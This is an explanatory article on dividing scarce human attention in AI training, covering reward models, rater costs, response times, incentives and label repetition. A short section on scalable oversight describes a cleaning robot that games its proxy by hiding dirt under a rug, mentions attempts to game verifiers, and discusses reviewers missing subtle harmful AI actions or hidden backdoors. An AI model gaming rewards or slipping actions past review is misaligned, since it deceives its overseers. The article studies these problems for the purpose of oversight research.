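# How to measure and allocate limited human attention when training AI systems

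## What does it mean to budget human attention in training?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, which comes next, developers shape what the model does with that knowledge, such as whether it follows instructions, protects private information and writes code that runs. To do this, they need to tell good work from bad, and for many kinds of work the most trustworthy way is to have a competent person check it. Such people are scarce, get tired and charge for their time, so every developer has a limited budget of human attention and has to decide how to divide it.

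A *case* is one item for a judge to evaluate, such as a prompt with two responses or a finished piece of work by an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor). A *judgment* is one judge's verdict on one case. A *label* is the verdict that training finally uses, and it may combine several judgments. *Depth* is how much feedback each case receives, measured in repeated judgments, minutes or detail. *Coverage* is how many different cases, and how many kinds of case, receive any feedback. With a fixed budget, spending more on depth leaves less for coverage.

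### Where people judge a model's work

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors supplied the human judgment. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They also ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt in a set of 33,000. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how well the contractors would like that response. The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. In this step, the model answered 31,000 prompts that no person had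 labeled, and the reward model scored the answers.

Why ask for comparisons when example answers teach directly? Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, and that tone or politeness has no single correct answer to imitate. The price of that ease is that a comparison gives no score. Developers recover scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

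$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training fits the reward function that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter.

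In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so one person's judgment is a noisy measure of what the group would prefer, and there is a case for asking more than one person. A raw count of labels can also make coverage look much wider than it is. A ranking of four responses contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, but either ranking covers only one prompt. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones) after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

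The reward model makes this arrangement practical by reducing the amount of human feedback needed. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) estimated that, for simulated robots and Atari games, learning a separate reward model cut the human interaction needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. However, a model under training can drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned starting point. The penalty limits the damage but adds no information about the kinds of response that no judge saw.

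### What people still judge in 2026

RL needs a score for every response, and by 2026 much of that score comes from sources other than a model of human preferences. In mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Developers call training on these checks RL from verifiable rewards, and *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, describes it as the dominant post-training method for reasoning. For open-ended work, many developers use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge, a model that gives verdicts in place of a person, assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports as evidence that rubrics, model judges and programmatic checks are all used in large-scale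 training.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives a concrete account in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Simple rules or test cases score whatever is easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation, and trained the language model itself to judge responses against rubrics. It reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The company is describing its own product and "minimal" doesn't give a number, but the change is clearly toward less human annotation.

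As a result, human attention has shifted from comparing responses to designing and checking the rubrics and verifiers that score them. Somebody has to decide what a rubric contains. Automatic checks require similar decisions, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. Somebody also has to notice when a check is wrong. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists several kinds of test, including attempts to game a verifier, that showed broad reward signals to be brittle. An hour spent on a rubric can be worth far more than an hour of comparisons because it affects every response the rubric later scores, but a mistake in the rubric affects all of those responses too.

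Direct human judgments are also useful, particularly when the question is what people would accept. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains agents to handle personal information, gives an example of depth in the sense used here. For each training prompt, two to six people (2.47 on average) choose between two responses, mark whether each one leaks something sensitive or omits something relevant, and write out their reasons. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, includes preference data from RL in its description of the training text, although preference data can come from models as well as people.

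### Two readings of scalable oversight

Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*: how to supervise AI systems when accurate human judgment is too expensive or too unreliable to apply to everything they do. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which sorts accidents by cause. One cause it describes is that a designer knows the right objective, or could find it out by asking a person each time, but can ask only occasionally. The system then has to extrapolate from a few samples and may do so badly.

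"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody will spend those hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that take less time to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The robot can score well on both by sweeping the mess under a rug.

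Amodei and colleagues describe a "limited oversight budget" and suggest combining rare calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy. They formalise this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance across all of them. The episodes with visible rewards can be chosen at random, or the agent can request the reward where it would learn most, a version they found more interesting. The simplest baseline discards the unlabelled episodes, which they expected to make learning very slow. A better agent would learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions. A cleaning robot, for example, might learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less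 effort and is often good enough.

They also hoped that such an agent would avoid the rug trick, because it needs the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, and hiding dirt breaks that link. This works only if the detailed inspection includes lifting the rug. Rare reviews have to be deep enough to catch what the proxy misses. Otherwise, they use more human attention to get the same result as the proxy.

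Later writers often had a different difficulty in mind, that the human judge cannot understand the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) goes further and defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) discusses both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour itself.

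In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for returning the focus to the cost of human review. In the situation he considers more central, an AI takes a great many actions and a person could eventually understand any one of them, but nobody has time to understand them all. The developer therefore has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a bad action can be before the reviewer misses it. No developer will set that budget anywhere near the budget of the whole project, so in practice people will not understand many of the actions that they could. For example, if an agent takes a million actions and its developer can pay for 1,000 hours of review, reviewers can spend 3.6 seconds on each action, or an hour on one action in every thousand.

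Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. He thinks it matters most for the first very powerful models, which he expects to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the entire project budget examining it, but very plausible that they would miss it in the few minutes they actually spend. This argument depends on his forecast of those models' abilities, so a reader who expects a sudden jump well past human ability has less reason to accept it.

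In the forum discussion under his essay, one commenter questioned the idea of "understanding an action", asking what it could mean to understand a single left turn by a maze-solving AI apart from its plan for the whole maze. The reply offered a better example, in which an AI agent fixes a bug, runs tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to rate the change and determine whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole, and so needs to understand parts of the code, the tests and the purpose of the change. The reviewer does not need to know the best possible fix, only how good this one is. For the maze, checking where the AI ended up, and how quickly, is probably enough. I think whoever sets a per-action budget must first decide where one case ends and the next begins, because that choice affects how much attention each case needs.

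Another commenter endorsed the quantitative picture but pointed to *obfuscated arguments*, long chains of reasoning that contain an error nobody can efficiently locate. Extra time helps little with these, so the cost-based definition applies only where more time improves the verdict. How quickly verdicts improve with time is an empirical question, and Shlegeris asked for research on it, especially for tasks such as auditing code for hidden backdoors. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) adopted the cost-based definition and measured how best to divide a fixed budget between cheap, error-prone labels and expensive, accurate ones.

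Their question follows from another of his conjectures. If larger models learn more from each example, developers training them may do best to buy far fewer labels than they do now and pay far more for each.

### The budget as an equation

Suppose a developer selects $N$ cases. Preparing case $i$ costs $p_i$, which covers things like writing the prompt, generating the responses or running an agent until it finishes. Then $n_i$ judges each spend $t_i$ minutes on the case at a wage of $w_i$ per minute. The budget is

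$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( p_i + n_i \, t_i \, w_i \right)$$

Coverage is $N$, together with the variety of the cases. Depth sits in $n_i$ and $t_i$, and in the detail of what judges record. With no preparation costs, 1,000 hours of work buys 60,000 one-minute judgments or 1,000 one-hour reviews. Preparation changes the terms of the trade, as an invented example shows. Take a budget of $60,000, a wage of $1 a minute and the same plan for every case:

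| Plan for each case | Cases if preparation is free | Cases if preparation costs $2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One judge, 1 minute | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Three judges, 1 minute each | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| One judge, 10 minutes | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| One judge, 60 minutes | 1,000 | 967 |

When preparation is free, going from one judge to three cuts coverage by two-thirds. When preparation costs $2 per case, the same step cuts coverage by only 40%, because the developer pays for preparation once and the two extra judgments add proportionally less to the total. For hour-long reviews, the preparation cost makes little difference. Real prices vary a great deal. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human preference example at about $1.30 and a machine-made one at one or two cents.

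The developer still has to choose which cases to include, how many judgments each one gets, how long a judgment lasts, who makes it and what form it takes. These choices affect one another, since a written explanation takes longer than a click, and an expert may cost more per minute but need fewer minutes. The choice of judge also affects whose standards the model learns. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI screened candidate labelers for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%, so the contractors partly extended the researchers' judgment to more cases than the researchers could have handled.

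The equation gives the amount of human attention a plan uses, but not the plan's value. To rank two plans that use the same amount, we also need to estimate how much each would improve the trained model.

A total number of hours also leaves out timing. Shlegeris separates *throughput*, the number of labels of a given quality that a budget can produce, from *latency*, the delay before a label arrives. Ten reviewers working 40-hour weeks take two and a half weeks to deliver 1,000 hours, while a hundred reviewers take ten working hours, for the same wage bill. Hiring more people shortens the queue but not the time each review takes. Slow labels hurt training that updates the model continually, because a label may arrive after the model has changed. They also leave agents idle when a risky action has to wait for approval.

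## How are rater time and care measured, and what does a judgment cost?

Time and money are easy to record, but hours don't show whether a rater read carefully or guessed. Care is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly, so developers infer it from a rater's mistakes, disagreements between raters, or how quickly a rater decides.

### Minutes and prices

Skywork AI releases reward models for others to use. Its paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair of responses. Together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and the whole effort took about nine months.

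Even if every pair had taken the full five minutes, judging 3,000 pairs would have taken 250 hours, less than a third of the 800 hours that twenty people working full time have in a week. The annotators may have worked part time, or they may have spent much of the week on instructions, discussion and pairs they threw away. Minutes per judgment don't include any of that, so a developer who plans from them alone will probably expect too many labels.

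Price isn't a good measure of rater time either. The slowest judgments took 30 times as long as the fastest, but the highest price was only seven times the lowest. If the slowest judgments were also the most expensive, pay fell from 60 cents a minute for the fastest to 14 cents for the slowest. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay, so another developer might have to pay more for the same work.

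Other estimates are higher. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to split a budget between SFT and RL, assumes that human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00 per example. It takes that range from papers published in 2021 and 2024 rather than from a new survey of wages. Banerjee and colleagues give a still higher figure of $1.30 for a preference example. These estimates cover different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether prices are rising.

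Wang and colleagues also estimated that the computing needed to train on one example costs from $0.00002, for SFT on a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to $0.0003, for preference training on a model with eight billion. At those rates, 10,000 human-labeled examples cost $5,000 to $10,000 to label and $0.20 to $3 to train on. They price machine-made labels at about a tenth of a cent each, which makes the gap much smaller.

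The comparison supports treating human labor as the main cost, but only for the kind of training it covered. It used small models and a cheap method that updates a small set of added weights, and it left out the cost of infrastructure and engineering. A larger model costs more to train on each example, and an agent that works for hours also has a high preparation cost.

None of these prices is for expert labor. Some of the pairs Skywork's annotators saw were hard to judge without specialist knowledge, and Liu and colleagues saw AI models with tools as the only practical alternative to "expensive expert annotation services". A hypothetical specialist who charges $120 an hour and needs 30 minutes per judgment would cost $60 per judgment, about 86 times Skywork's highest price. If Skywork's highest price was for a five-minute judgment, the specialist's hourly rate is about 14 times higher and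 each judgment takes six times as long. A developer who budgets for the higher rate but not the longer review will underestimate the cost.

### Errors, agreement and hidden tests

The most direct way to measure care is to slip cases with known answers, called *gold questions*, into a rater's work and count the mistakes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes how people who run labeling projects use gold questions to screen raters, give more weight to reliable raters and decide bonuses.

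Measuring one rater's accuracy takes many gold questions. Suppose a rater makes mistakes on 20% of cases. With 50 gold questions, the measured error rate will vary by chance, falling between about 9% and 31% roughly 95% of the time. If one case in 20 is a gold question, the rater has to judge 1,000 cases to give the developer even this rough estimate.

Gold questions also tend to be ones with a clear answer. A rater who is careful with arithmetic may be careless when judging whether a reply is tactful, and a test made only of arithmetic questions won't detect that. The known answers can also be wrong, or can depend on tools that the rater being tested doesn't have.

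Liu and colleagues took pairs from Skywork's data that people had already verified and had them labeled again in several ways. People working without AI tools matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The original annotators could use search engines and AI models, so some mismatches on objective pairs may reflect a missing tool rather than a lack of care. A mismatch on a subjective pair may not be an error. The original annotators also favored clear-cut pairs and discarded those they could not decide, so these percentages probably overstate how well people would do on everything a model produces.

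When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can still check how often raters agree. If two raters each choose the better of two responses with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. The 73% agreement between OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors would correspond to $q = 0.84$. However, two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If both options are equally popular, 73% agreement gives a kappa of $(0.73 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.46$.

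Inferring accuracy from agreement in this way requires that raters make independent mistakes and that each case have a single right answer. Often neither condition holds. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can share mistakes. For example, raters who have to pick text that satisfies a set of constraints may drift toward evasive answers with little content. They would agree with one another and all be wrong. Careful raters also sometimes disagree because they want different things from the model.

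More time does not guarantee that reviewers find mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The hours recorded would make such a review look thorough, and comparing two reviewers' judgments would not reveal errors that both had missed. Training a model on the approval of fallible judges can therefore raise approval without making the model's output more correct.

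### What response time can reveal

A labeling website can record how long each verdict takes at almost no cost. Psychologists have long used decision times to study how strongly people prefer one option to another. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close, so the time can indicate how close the options were, which the verdict alone doesn't show.

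The usual mathematical account is the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a person comparing A with B builds up noisy evidence over time. The evidence starts at zero and moves at an average speed $v$, the drift, which is the difference in value between the options. It also wanders randomly. When it reaches $+a$ the person chooses A, and when it reaches $-a$ the person chooses B. A more cautious person has a larger $a$, and so decides more slowly and more consistently. If we score a choice of A as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$, the model gives

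$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean choice} = \tanh(av), \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from $-1$ to $+1$ and flattens out at both ends. The formula for $P(A)$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward difference of $2av$. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time removes the tanh:

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

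The random wandering averages out to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is $v$ times the mean time. The evidence always ends at either $+a$ or $-a$, so its average is also $a$ times the mean choice. Setting these two expressions equal gives the ratio.

With $a = 1$, the numbers look like this:

| Strength of preference ($v$) | Better option wins | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
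|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

As the preference gets stronger, choices become nearly unanimous. If 20 people judge a pair with $v = 3$, they will all pick the same response about 95% of the time. With $v = 2$, they will still all agree about 70% of the time, so a unanimous vote does little to distinguish the two values. The mean decision time is more useful here because it falls by almost a third between $v = 2$ and $v = 3$. But individual times are noisy. At $v = 3$ the standard deviation is about 0.19 around a mean of 0.33, so a developer needs to average over many verdicts or combine information across many pairs.

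Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, did the second of these. Their method divides the average choice by the average decision time for each pair, then fits a linear function from the options' features to those ratios. They compared it with the usual method, which uses choices alone, by analyzing a weight that measures how much each comparison helps the estimate. With $a = 1$, the weight from choices alone drops from 0.42 at $v = 1$ to 0.01 at $v = 3$. When times are included, the weight is at least the shortest mean decision time among the pairs in the dataset, which is 0.33 if every pair has $v = 3$.

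They then tested the method on a task in which an algorithm selects comparisons for a person to answer, drops the weakest options in stages and picks a winner, all within a fixed budget of the person's time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to individual participants in three real datasets of choices and response times, and simulated how each participant would answer. Including response times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong winner. Concentrating on close comparisons, which are the most informative when only choices count, did worse in these simulations, partly because close comparisons take longest to answer. When $a = 1$, a pair with no difference takes 1.0 unit of time on average, three times as long as a pair with $v = 3$.

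These simulated people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly because the model generated their answers. The real datasets make the simulated speeds and preferences more realistic, but they can't show how well the method works on people who don't follow the model.

Reward models for language and images are rarely linear, and most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to this setting. The obvious approach is to predict the average time $t$ for each pair and choose the reward difference $r$ that makes $r \times t$ match the recorded choices. But any error in the predicted time then goes straight into the reward. They minimise this instead:

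$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the choice, $T$ is the time the person took, and $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference. The extra term corrects for the gap between the actual and predicted times. It makes small errors in $t$ and $\tilde r$ cancel to first order, so a 10% error in a first estimate has an effect on the order of 1%. For linear rewards, they prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, and much more slowly when times are included. In experiments with linear functions, small neural networks and Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, their loss recovered rewards more accurately than a loss that used only choices.

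All the response times in those experiments were simulated, including those for Pick-a-Pic, where an existing scoring model replaced people's real preferences. The results show that the loss works when response times follow the drift-diffusion model. They are weaker evidence about raters reading two long answers, because reading time depends on the text. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that this time may vary in language tasks, although they show that their loss is not very sensitive to small errors in it.

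Raters also differ in speed. Suppose Ana takes 4 seconds when she has a strong preference and 8 when she has a weak one, while Ben takes 10 and 20. If a developer pools their times, Ana's weak preference looks stronger than Ben's strong one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing times only within a group, such as the verdicts of one annotator or verdicts on texts of similar complexity. It ranks the verdicts in each group from fastest to slowest and encourages the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. Because only the order within a group is used, Ben's slower pace doesn't matter when verdicts are grouped by annotator. A verdict that is alone in its group gets ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

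On synthetic data, where each group had its own random speed, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry training on the full dataset with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the times. These times were simulated too, so the saving may not carry over to real raters. In their experiment with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues treated agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference and did not use response times.

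Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a model shown only a new person's choices cannot always learn that person's preferences, even from unlimited examples, and that adding response times solves the problem. Their proof covers a simplified one-layer network, so it does not establish what larger models could learn from choices alone.

For text, I expect much of the variation in response time to have little to do with preference. In the table above, going from $v = 0.5$ to $v = 3$ cuts the mean time by less than a factor of three. Skywork's annotators took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes, a factor of 30, and some of them searched for facts or had code run. Li and colleagues also warn that the attention of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) can vary. A rater who clicks without reading answers quickly, and any method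 that treats speed as a sign of strong preference will count that click as one. Response time works best as a measure of preference when the developer has already checked that the raters are paying attention.

### How pay and tiredness affect care

Many raters earn a fixed amount per item, which rewards them for rushing. If the rate were 30 cents per item, a rater who spent a minute on each would earn $18 an hour, and one who spent 20 seconds would earn $54. Casper and colleagues list this incentive to cut corners among the causes of poor feedback, along with boredom, time pressure and fading attention. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but doesn't reward careful checking.

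The survey treats fading attention as a known cause of mistakes but doesn't estimate how fast accuracy falls over a shift, which a developer needs to know to set a sensible shift length. The developer could measure this, at some expense, by spreading gold questions through the day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% in the first hour to 20% in the last, the developer needs about 200 gold questions in each of those hours, pooled across raters. The developer should also randomise the order of the cases, because harder cases arriving late in the day would look the same as fatigue.

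AI assistance also makes it harder to measure a rater's care. A labeling tool may suggest an answer for the rater to confirm or correct, and raters can also consult a chatbot on their own. Skywork let its annotators use AI models but banned them from relying entirely on the models. Such a rule is hard to enforce when the AI is usually right, because a rater who accepts every suggestion will look accurate, and two raters who do so will agree with each other perfectly.

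Yin and colleagues analyse this with a model of a rater who weighs pay against effort. The AI's suggestion is wrong with probability $p$. The rater chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1, and catches a wrong suggestion with probability $q(e)$, which rises with effort. The final label is therefore correct with probability

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

Suppose, as in one of their illustrations, that $q(e) = e$ and the effort costs the rater $e^2/2$. If the rater earns $R$ for each correct label, the expected payoff is $R(1 - p + pe) - e^2/2$, and the rater does best by choosing $e = Rp$. When the AI makes fewer mistakes, effort earns less, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. To keep the rater at half effort, the developer has to set $R = 0.5/p$:

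| AI error rate | Pay per correct label for half effort | Average sentinel bonus per task for half effort |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 |

The amounts are in the same units as the cost of effort, which is 0.125 here. Economists Bastani and Cachon described this problem for simple payment schemes in 2025. The new result is that the problem occurs under every payment rule based only on whether labels are correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy, gold questions and rewards for agreeing with other raters. Under any such rule, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

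How fast pay must rise as the AI improves depends on the payment rule. With flat pay per correct label, cutting the AI's error rate $p$ from 10% to 1% multiplies the required pay by about ten. The general theorem guarantees only that, for a rater who values each dollar equally, pay must rise at least in proportion to $\log(1/p)$, which doubles over the same range. The theorem therefore rules out a fixed price that works for every future AI, but it does not rule out cleverer payment rules that stay affordable for some time.

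Ordinary gold questions fail to catch raters who accept every AI suggestion, because the AI usually gets these questions right. If it is right 99% of the time, such a rater passes about 99% of them. Yin and colleagues propose *sentinel tasks*, in which the developer knows the right answer, shows the rater a wrong suggestion, and pays a bonus for correcting it. If a fraction $\rho$ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $b$, the rater in the example above chooses effort $e = \rho b$, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. With sentinels at 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the rater works at half effort and catches half of the sentinels. The average bonus is then $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.25$ per task, the figure in the last column of the table.

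Sentinels have drawbacks that the table leaves out. At a rate of 5%, one judgment in 20 produces no new label. Raters must also be unable to tell sentinels from ordinary tasks, or they will save their effort for the ones that pay. To make a sentinel, the developer can insert an error into a correct suggestion, which is easy to do at scale, but the error may look unnatural. The developer can also reuse real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. These look natural but may be in short supply, especially if the AI is very accurate.

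Yin and colleagues report that, in their experiments, combining sentinels with a method for choosing which tasks to label gave a better trade-off between cost and error than either approach alone. The guarantee applies to rational raters who know the AI's error rate, the share of sentinels and the size of the bonus. Real raters might misjudge any of these, or take pride in their work even when nobody checks it.

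The model also assumes that full effort always catches the error. The people who had unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in summaries, which suggests that this assumption is wrong for some kinds of work. Better incentives can get raters to read more closely, but when close reading isn't enough, the developer needs a more capable judge or an easier question.

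## Is it better to judge one case several times or many cases once?

Suppose a developer's judges pick the better of two responses 70% of the time. Asking three judges about each case and taking the majority makes the labels more accurate, but the same money would buy single judgments on three times as many cases. When new cases cost nothing to prepare, the larger set of less accurate labels is usually better for training. Preparation costs and the purpose of the labels can change the answer.

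### What a noisy label is worth

Score the correct verdict $y$ on a case as $+1$ if response A is better and $-1$ if B is better. A judge reports $y$ with probability $p$ and the opposite otherwise, so the average verdict is

$$p\,y + (1-p)(-y) = (2p-1)\,y$$

At $p = 0.7$, the average verdict is only 0.4 times the truth. Now suppose that training has to learn whether some feature of a response, such as citing a source, makes the response better. The judges' mistakes shrink the apparent effect of that feature by a factor of $2p-1$. The random variation between cases stays about the same size, and averaging over $N$ cases reduces it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The effect therefore stands out from the noise in proportion to $(2p-1)\sqrt{N}$. Squaring this gives a measure that grows in step with the number of cases:

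$$\text{value} = N\,(2p-1)^2$$

One unit is the value of one perfectly labeled case. With 12,000 judgments at $p = 0.7$, labeling 12,000 cases once each is worth $12{,}000 \times 0.16 = 1{,}920$ units. Three votes on each of 4,000 cases give a correct majority with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$, so those labels are worth $4{,}000 \times 0.568^2$, or about 1,290 units.

This calculation is an illustration that depends on several assumptions: judges make mistakes independently, at the same rate on every case and in both directions; each feature explains only a small part of which response is better; and the last case adds as much information as the first. If all the judges share a misconception, neither extra votes nor extra cases will remove it.

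Majority voting also discards the margin of the vote. When judges are right 70% of the time, a 3–0 vote is right 93% of the time, while a 2–1 vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single judgment. Giving unanimous labels more weight in training raises the value of the 4,000 cases to about 1,480 units, still less than 1,920.

As in the earlier budget table, preparation costs make repetition relatively cheaper. Let $c$ be the cost of preparing a case, measured in judgments. A budget of $B$ judgments then covers $B/(1+c)$ cases with one vote each or $B/(3+c)$ cases with three. At $p = 0.7$, three votes are the better choice once $c$ exceeds about 0.97, so roughly when preparing a case costs as much as judging it. The break-even point depends on the judges' accuracy:

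| One judge is right | Majority of three is right | Value of 12,000 single labels | Value of 4,000 majority labels | Break-even preparation cost, in judgments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 64.8% | 480 | 350 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1,920 | 1,290 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 4,320 | 2,510 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 7,680 | 3,560 | 4.1 |

A second opinion helps less when judges are more accurate. But even with very inaccurate judges, judging one case three times is never better than judging three cases once if preparing cases is free. Taking the majority of three votes multiplies the value of a case by $\left(\frac{3-(2p-1)^2}{2}\right)^2$, which is at most 2.25, but requires three times as many judgments.

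In that table, with preparation at $2 per case, the budget paid for 20,000 one-minute cases with one judge each or 12,000 with three. If judges are right 70% of the time, the first plan is worth 3,200 units and the second about 3,870. If they are right 90% of the time, the first plan is better, at 12,800 units compared with about 10,690. For an hour-long review costing $60, the same $2 of preparation is only a thirtieth of the cost of a judgment, so one review per case would be better under this formula.

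### What happened in experiments

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested this trade-off with the same budget of 12,000 judgments. They used four datasets in which several people had labeled each text, and imitated a single judgment by drawing one person's label at random. The tasks were to detect offensive statements, decide whether one sentence follows from another, classify the sentiment of a text, and find the answer to a question in a news article. They trained three models of very different sizes, the largest with 750 million parameters. The average scores were:

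| Task | 12,000 cases, one label each | 4,000 cases, three labels each | 10,000 cases, 1,000 of them relabeled | 12,000 cases with the best available labels (over budget) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive statements | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Single labels beat majority labels in all 11 combinations of task and model (the smallest model could not do question answering). This consistency makes the result convincing, but the individual differences are less certain because repeated training runs varied by about half a point on the first two tasks, 1.5 points on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. The last column shows that accurate labels, which came from three to five judgments per case, improved the average score by only 0.5 to 1.5 points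 over single labels.

The texts already existed and took no work to prepare, which is the most favorable condition for judging many cases once. The labels contained real human mistakes and disagreements, so the result does not depend on the formula's assumption of simple random errors.

The relabeling plan in the fourth column is a compromise. The developer first collects one label for each of 10,000 cases and trains a model on them. The developer then collects two more labels for each of the 1,000 cases whose labels look most suspicious, and trains again using the majority label for those cases. The best version, Large Loss, treats a label as suspicious if the model still gives it a low probability after it has learned the general pattern but before it starts memorizing individual mistakes. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels it flagged differed from the best available label for the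 same case.

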